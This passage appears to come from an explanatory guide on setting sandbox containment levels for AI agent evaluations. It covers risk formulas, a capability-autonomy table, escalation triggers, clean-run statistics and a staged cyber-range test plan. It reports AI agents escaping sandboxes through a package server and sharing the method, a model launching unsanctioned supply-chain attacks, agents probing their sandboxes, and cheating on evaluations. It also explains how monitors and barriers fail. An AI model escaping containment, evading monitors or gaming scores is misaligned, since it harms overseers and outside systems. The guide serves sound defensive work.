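The choice of level depends almost entirely on the chance of high capability, which contributes 25 of the 25.5 points for level A in the first row. With these numbers, A is best if that chance is below about 0.6%, B is best up to about 2.2%, and C is best above that. Testers therefore gain little by arguing over whether a model is probably low or probably medium, and should spend the time on whether they can rule out high capability.

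### If nobody knows the chance of a release

The release chances are the least reliable numbers in the formula because nobody has measured them for a new model in a new sandbox. An error that changes them by the same proportion at every level may not matter much. With the first set of beliefs, C stays the best choice unless all the true chances are less than 44% of the assumed ones. If they are higher than assumed, C's lead grows.

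An error about level C alone is more serious. C costs 4 more than B, and it is worth the money only if it works. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that C has an undiscovered flaw that would certainly let a high-capability model out. The chance of a release by such a model is then

(0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.118

This raises C's total from 7.0 to 11.9, just below B's 12.1. If B has the same flaw, its total also rises, to about 16. If checking the sandbox reduced the chance of a flaw to 1%, C's total would fall to 7.5. The check would be worth up to 4.4 points, more than the difference in cost between B and C. This is a good reason to test the barriers a laboratory already has before buying stronger ones.

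Testers should also compare the lowest total with the loss from not running the evaluation. If skipping it would mean a loss of 10, because the developer would have to release the model with less information or wait, then C is worth using if its total is 7.5 but not if it is 11.9. WHO's biosafety method has a similar limit, beyond which the work should not go ahead.

### Planning for the worst case

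Some testers may feel that they can't honestly put a probability on high capability. They could instead choose the level with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst case at every level is a high-capability model, with losses of 500 for A, 202 for B and 26 for C, so this rule selects C whatever probability anyone assigns to high capability.

This rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it can waste a lot of effort. In the third row of the table, where the chance of high capability is only 0.2%, it would still require C, at a total of 6.0 instead of 1.2. It would also require any stricter level that lowered the worst-case total, however unlikely high capability was. If a fourth level added 20 to the total and cut the chance of a release by a high-capability model to 0.001, its worst case would be 21, so the rule would require it for every model tested.

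A compromise is to use the highest probability of high capability that a well-informed colleague would defend. If a team's estimates range from 0.2% to 5%, it plans for 5% and chooses C. Biosafety committees do something similar when they assign an unstudied relative of a BSL-4 pathogen to BSL-4. The worst-case rule itself makes most sense when a release could cause irreparable or unbounded damage.

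### A table of capability and autonomy

Few teams will have numbers good enough for the formula, and most will need a quicker method. A table of capability and autonomy can work because testers only have to estimate capability and can set autonomy themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes autonomy as a design decision that can change while the agent's capabilities stay the same.

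Companies that deploy agents have begun to separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from ExxonMobil with five levels for each. An agent's capability sets its maximum autonomy. Reviewers then choose a permitted level based on the possible impact, whether people could reverse the agent's actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the application needs a redesign.

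Testers often can't make an agent safer by reducing its autonomy, as an oil company usually can, because they want to measure what the agent can do without stopping for approval at every step. They have to compensate with stronger containment.

| Upper end of the capability estimate | A person approves each action | A person checks at set points | No approval during the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
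| Low | A | A | A |
| Medium | B | B | C |
| High | C | C | C |

The rows use the upper end of the capability estimate because, as the worked example showed, the most likely value is a poor guide. A model can still exceed the upper end. If a model rated medium has a 3% chance of actually being high, level C has a total of 6.6 in the example and level B has 8.4, so an unattended medium model gets C. B may be enough if a person is checking, because they might notice that the model is stronger than expected.

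Having a person approve the agent's commands doesn't justify a lower containment level for a high-capability model. Anthropic advises matching isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent, and few reviewers could recognise a new kind of exploit from a single command.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also lets autonomy raise a system's tier when capability alone would not. Its five-step autonomy scale runs from systems that only answer prompts to ones that can acquire resources, start other agents or change their own deployment. A system at either of the top two steps moves from Tier 2 towards Tier 3, on the grounds that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single malfunction. The paper also puts systems for high-consequence work, such as biological design or controlling infrastructure, in a higher tier than general-purpose systems with the same capability.

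Testers should then adjust the level for four features of the evaluation.

An agent with internet access can do more damage because it can reach other people's systems. Internet access should therefore raise the containment level by one, and at level C testers should allow it only after the offline stages of the test.

Reduced safeguards also raise the containment level by one, because they make a release more likely. OpenAI found this when it compared its models with and without their usual product setup.

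If the runs are much longer than any earlier test of the model, or allow far more tokens, testers should move down a row in the table and treat the model as more capable. A model that showed medium capability in a one-hour trial may show higher capability in a fifteen-hour run.

Evaluators should also raise the containment level when agents in different runs can contact each other, since agents that pool their discoveries can do more than any one of them alone. But removing the shared service that connects them usually takes less work than raising the level for every run that uses it.

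These steps can quickly raise the containment level. A medium model that a person checks at intervals starts at B and moves to C as soon as the testers reduce its safeguards. If a test at C needs another step up, the testers should make it smaller or postpone it. The exception is a model that can barely write a working script, which shouldn't go above B however many adjustments apply. Very few new flagship models will qualify for this exception.

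### When to move a test up or down

A containment level can become wrong during the evaluation. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI had relied on a static assessment made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as it goes on, so Alabi wants evaluators to reassess after every change what the model can do, which tools it has and whether it should continue.

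Any one of these should move a test up, or pause it until someone has decided:

- The developer has trained the model further or supplied a newer checkpoint.
- The agent has received a new tool, a credential or a much larger token budget.
- Early results mean that testers can no longer rule out the next capability class.
- An agent probes its sandbox, or produces network traffic that nobody can explain.
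- Traces of one run turn up in another.
- Someone discovers a flaw in a barrier, or learns that the task may be impossible.
- A similar model causes an incident somewhere else.

Testers should move to a lower containment level only when they have positive evidence that it is enough, not just because nothing has gone wrong. The best evidence is a change in the work. If the next test doesn't let the agent execute code, much of the hazard is gone, whatever the model's capability. Testers can also move down if the model, given good prompting, a full set of tools and enough tokens, still fails hard tasks that a high-capability model would usually pass. Or they can show that the lower level's barriers hold when this model attacks them. In each case, someone who isn't under deadline pressure to get the result should approve the change.

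Biosafety rules have the same imbalance, and METR has built a version of it into its evaluation platform. A single task can specify a stricter containment level than the rest of its set, but the platform rejects a task that specifies a weaker one.

Good behaviour shouldn't be a reason to lower a test's containment level. Astra left the tempting targets in OpenAI's simulated environment alone, but in September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers who had relaxed containment because of the first result would have been poorly prepared for those attacks.

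### How much does a clean record prove?

A run of evaluations without a release does provide some evidence, and there is a simple way to work out how much. If the chance of a release in each run is *q* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest *q* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

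By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no release in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a release is below about 1% per run. With only 30 such runs, the upper bound is about 10%.

Those limits are weaker than they look, because an evaluation consists of many runs. In the worked example, level C was supposed to have a 2% chance of a release by a high-capability model over the whole evaluation. If the evaluation has 100 runs, the chance per run has to be about 0.02%. Testers would need a clean record of

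3 / 0.0002 = 15,000 runs

to support that figure, or 150 times as many runs as they were planning. In practice they will never get it from experience alone, so the case for a low release chance has to rest mostly on the design of the barriers and on deliberate attempts to break them.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every release. If they detect only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. This is a serious problem for AI evaluations because Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months and would have counted as clean runs.

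The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent, which is an even bigger assumption. In OpenAI's earliest known case, an agent wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, but no agent is known to have reached the internet through the server until 26 May. Anyone counting clean runs during those five weeks would have become steadily more confident. Then one agent succeeded, and the agents shared the method. The rule doesn't apply to runs that can leave messages for each other, because they are not independent trials.

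The count of clean runs has to start again when conditions change. Three hundred clean runs with a million tokens each don't set a limit for runs with 50 million, and a record from one checkpoint doesn't carry over to the next. Testers who change something every week may never build up a useful record.

Even a valid limit applies only to how often releases happen in that set-up, not to what the model could do. The agents may have been able to get out but had no reason to try, perhaps because every task was solvable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the related point that completing a task proves a model has at least that much capability. It accepts that statistical predictions can be made about similar tasks under the same controlled conditions, but cautions that it isn't clear how well a capability shown in one context carries over to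 another. A clean record should therefore inform the estimate of *q* and leave the estimate of *p* unchanged.

### Could strict containment lead to a mistake later?

One objection to starting with strict containment is that the model may fail for lack of tools, leading the testers to choose too low a containment level for the next test.

This can certainly happen, but it depends on how the testers interpret the failure. Return to the model with a 5% chance of being high, and suppose that only a high-capability model could pass the test. If missing tools would make even a high-capability model fail 60% of the time, the chance that a model which fails is nevertheless high is

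(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 3.1%

Level C is still the best choice because it has the lowest total, 6.6 compared with 8.2 for B. Testers who treated the failure as proof that the agent is weak would choose A, which has a total of 15.8.

Now suppose that the testers preload the sandbox with the tools an attacker would download, so that a high-capability model would fail only 20% of the time. After a failure, the chance of high capability is about 1.0% and level B becomes the best choice. The same score can justify a lower level in one test and not in the other. Testers should therefore record the containment, tools and token budget next to every score, because a later team that sees only "failed" cannot tell whether the result justifies a lower level.

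### If the strictest level is affordable, why have tiers?

The opposite objection is that a well-funded laboratory should run everything at level C. The formula partly supports this. Level C has the lowest chance of a release for every class of model, so it would always be the best choice if it cost nothing extra. With a 1% chance of high capability, C becomes a better choice than B once its cost falls from 6 to about 3.8. As secure sandboxes become cheaper and easier to use, laboratories should run more tests in them.

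Current practice is already moving toward stricter defaults. METR recommends its strict level for any evaluation that can run under it. OpenAI is raising the minimum protection for all its research, with extra safeguards for higher-risk work. For cyber evaluations of new flagship models, one strict level is probably the right default, and debating tiers at length would waste time.

Strict containment is less convincing as a rule for every evaluation. Some of its drawbacks are technical, and a larger budget doesn't remove them. For example, METR's stronger sandboxes don't support graphics processors, so an evaluation of how well a model trains other models may be impossible at the strictest level. Someone still has to decide which barriers that evaluation can do without. Staff may also start looking for ways around heavy precautions on harmless tests.

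A laboratory that uses containment level C for every test would still have to estimate each new model's capability, to decide whether C is enough to run the test at all.

### Taking one new model through a staged test

Suppose a developer wants to run a new model 200 times on a cyber range, with reduced safeguards and no approvals. The model's predecessor is six months old, and the range of estimates for the new model includes high capability. The table gives level C. Before the runs start, the testers write down what is in scope, what will make them stop, and who can stop the runs without asking anyone.

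Evaluators first test the sandbox without an agent, which takes perhaps a day. From inside it, they try to connect to the internet, the developer's own network and neighbouring sandboxes. They list every service the sandbox can reach and find out what each of those services can reach. They also make sure that the keys for the model stay outside the sandbox, and either confirm that the range is solvable or record that this is unknown. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

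Next comes the supervised escape test from Anthropic's rules. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the rule of three limits the chance of success to about 1% per attempt. But if every one of the 200 planned runs tried equally hard, the chance of at least one escape could still be as high as

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

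Most runs won't try that hard, and the second network barrier and the monitor are still in place. Even so, the testers shouldn't treat 300 failed attempts as a reason to relax either one.

The first real runs are short and offline. The testers do five, one at a time, with a small token budget, and read each transcript before starting the next. They look more for signs of trouble than for a score. They have reason to stop if the agent spends its time studying the sandbox instead of the range, or if it finds its task impossible.

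If nothing goes wrong, the testers move to full-length runs, still offline, in batches of 10, 40 and then the rest. Every run gets a fresh sandbox and can't write to anything that another run can read. Small early batches limit how many agents can be active before anyone learns of a problem. Between batches, the testers revisit their estimate of the model's capability. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the testers also check that any run scored as a success actually solved the range.

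The evaluation may well end with the offline runs. If the model solves the range, the testers have shown that it has the capability and don't need to give it internet access. If it fails every time, they look at what it tried to download, check those files and put copies in the sandbox, much as malware analysts did. A second offline attempt with the right tools is much safer than a live connection and may show whether the model has the capability.

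Limited access is justified only if doubt remains. For this, Anthropic requires that testers be able to reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Testers can check this in advance, for example by acting out 60 different violations in the sandbox and seeing whether the monitor stops them. If it stops all 60, the rule of three puts the miss rate below about 5% with 95% confidence, but only for violations like the ones they thought to test.

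The agent then gets read-only access to a few named sites, through a proxy that serves one run at a time. The monitor can block actions before they happen, and a person watches. Decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them would be useful here. OpenAI is adding such decoys and building tools to halt every run of a given model or task at once. The testers start with a single run. If it stays in scope, they try a few more and compare the results with the offline runs to see whether the access made a difference. If it didn't, they turn the access off.

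At the end, the evaluators record the score together with the exact checkpoint, token budget, tools and containment level, and set an expiry date for that level. Testing of the next checkpoint starts offline again, even if it arrives only a week later.
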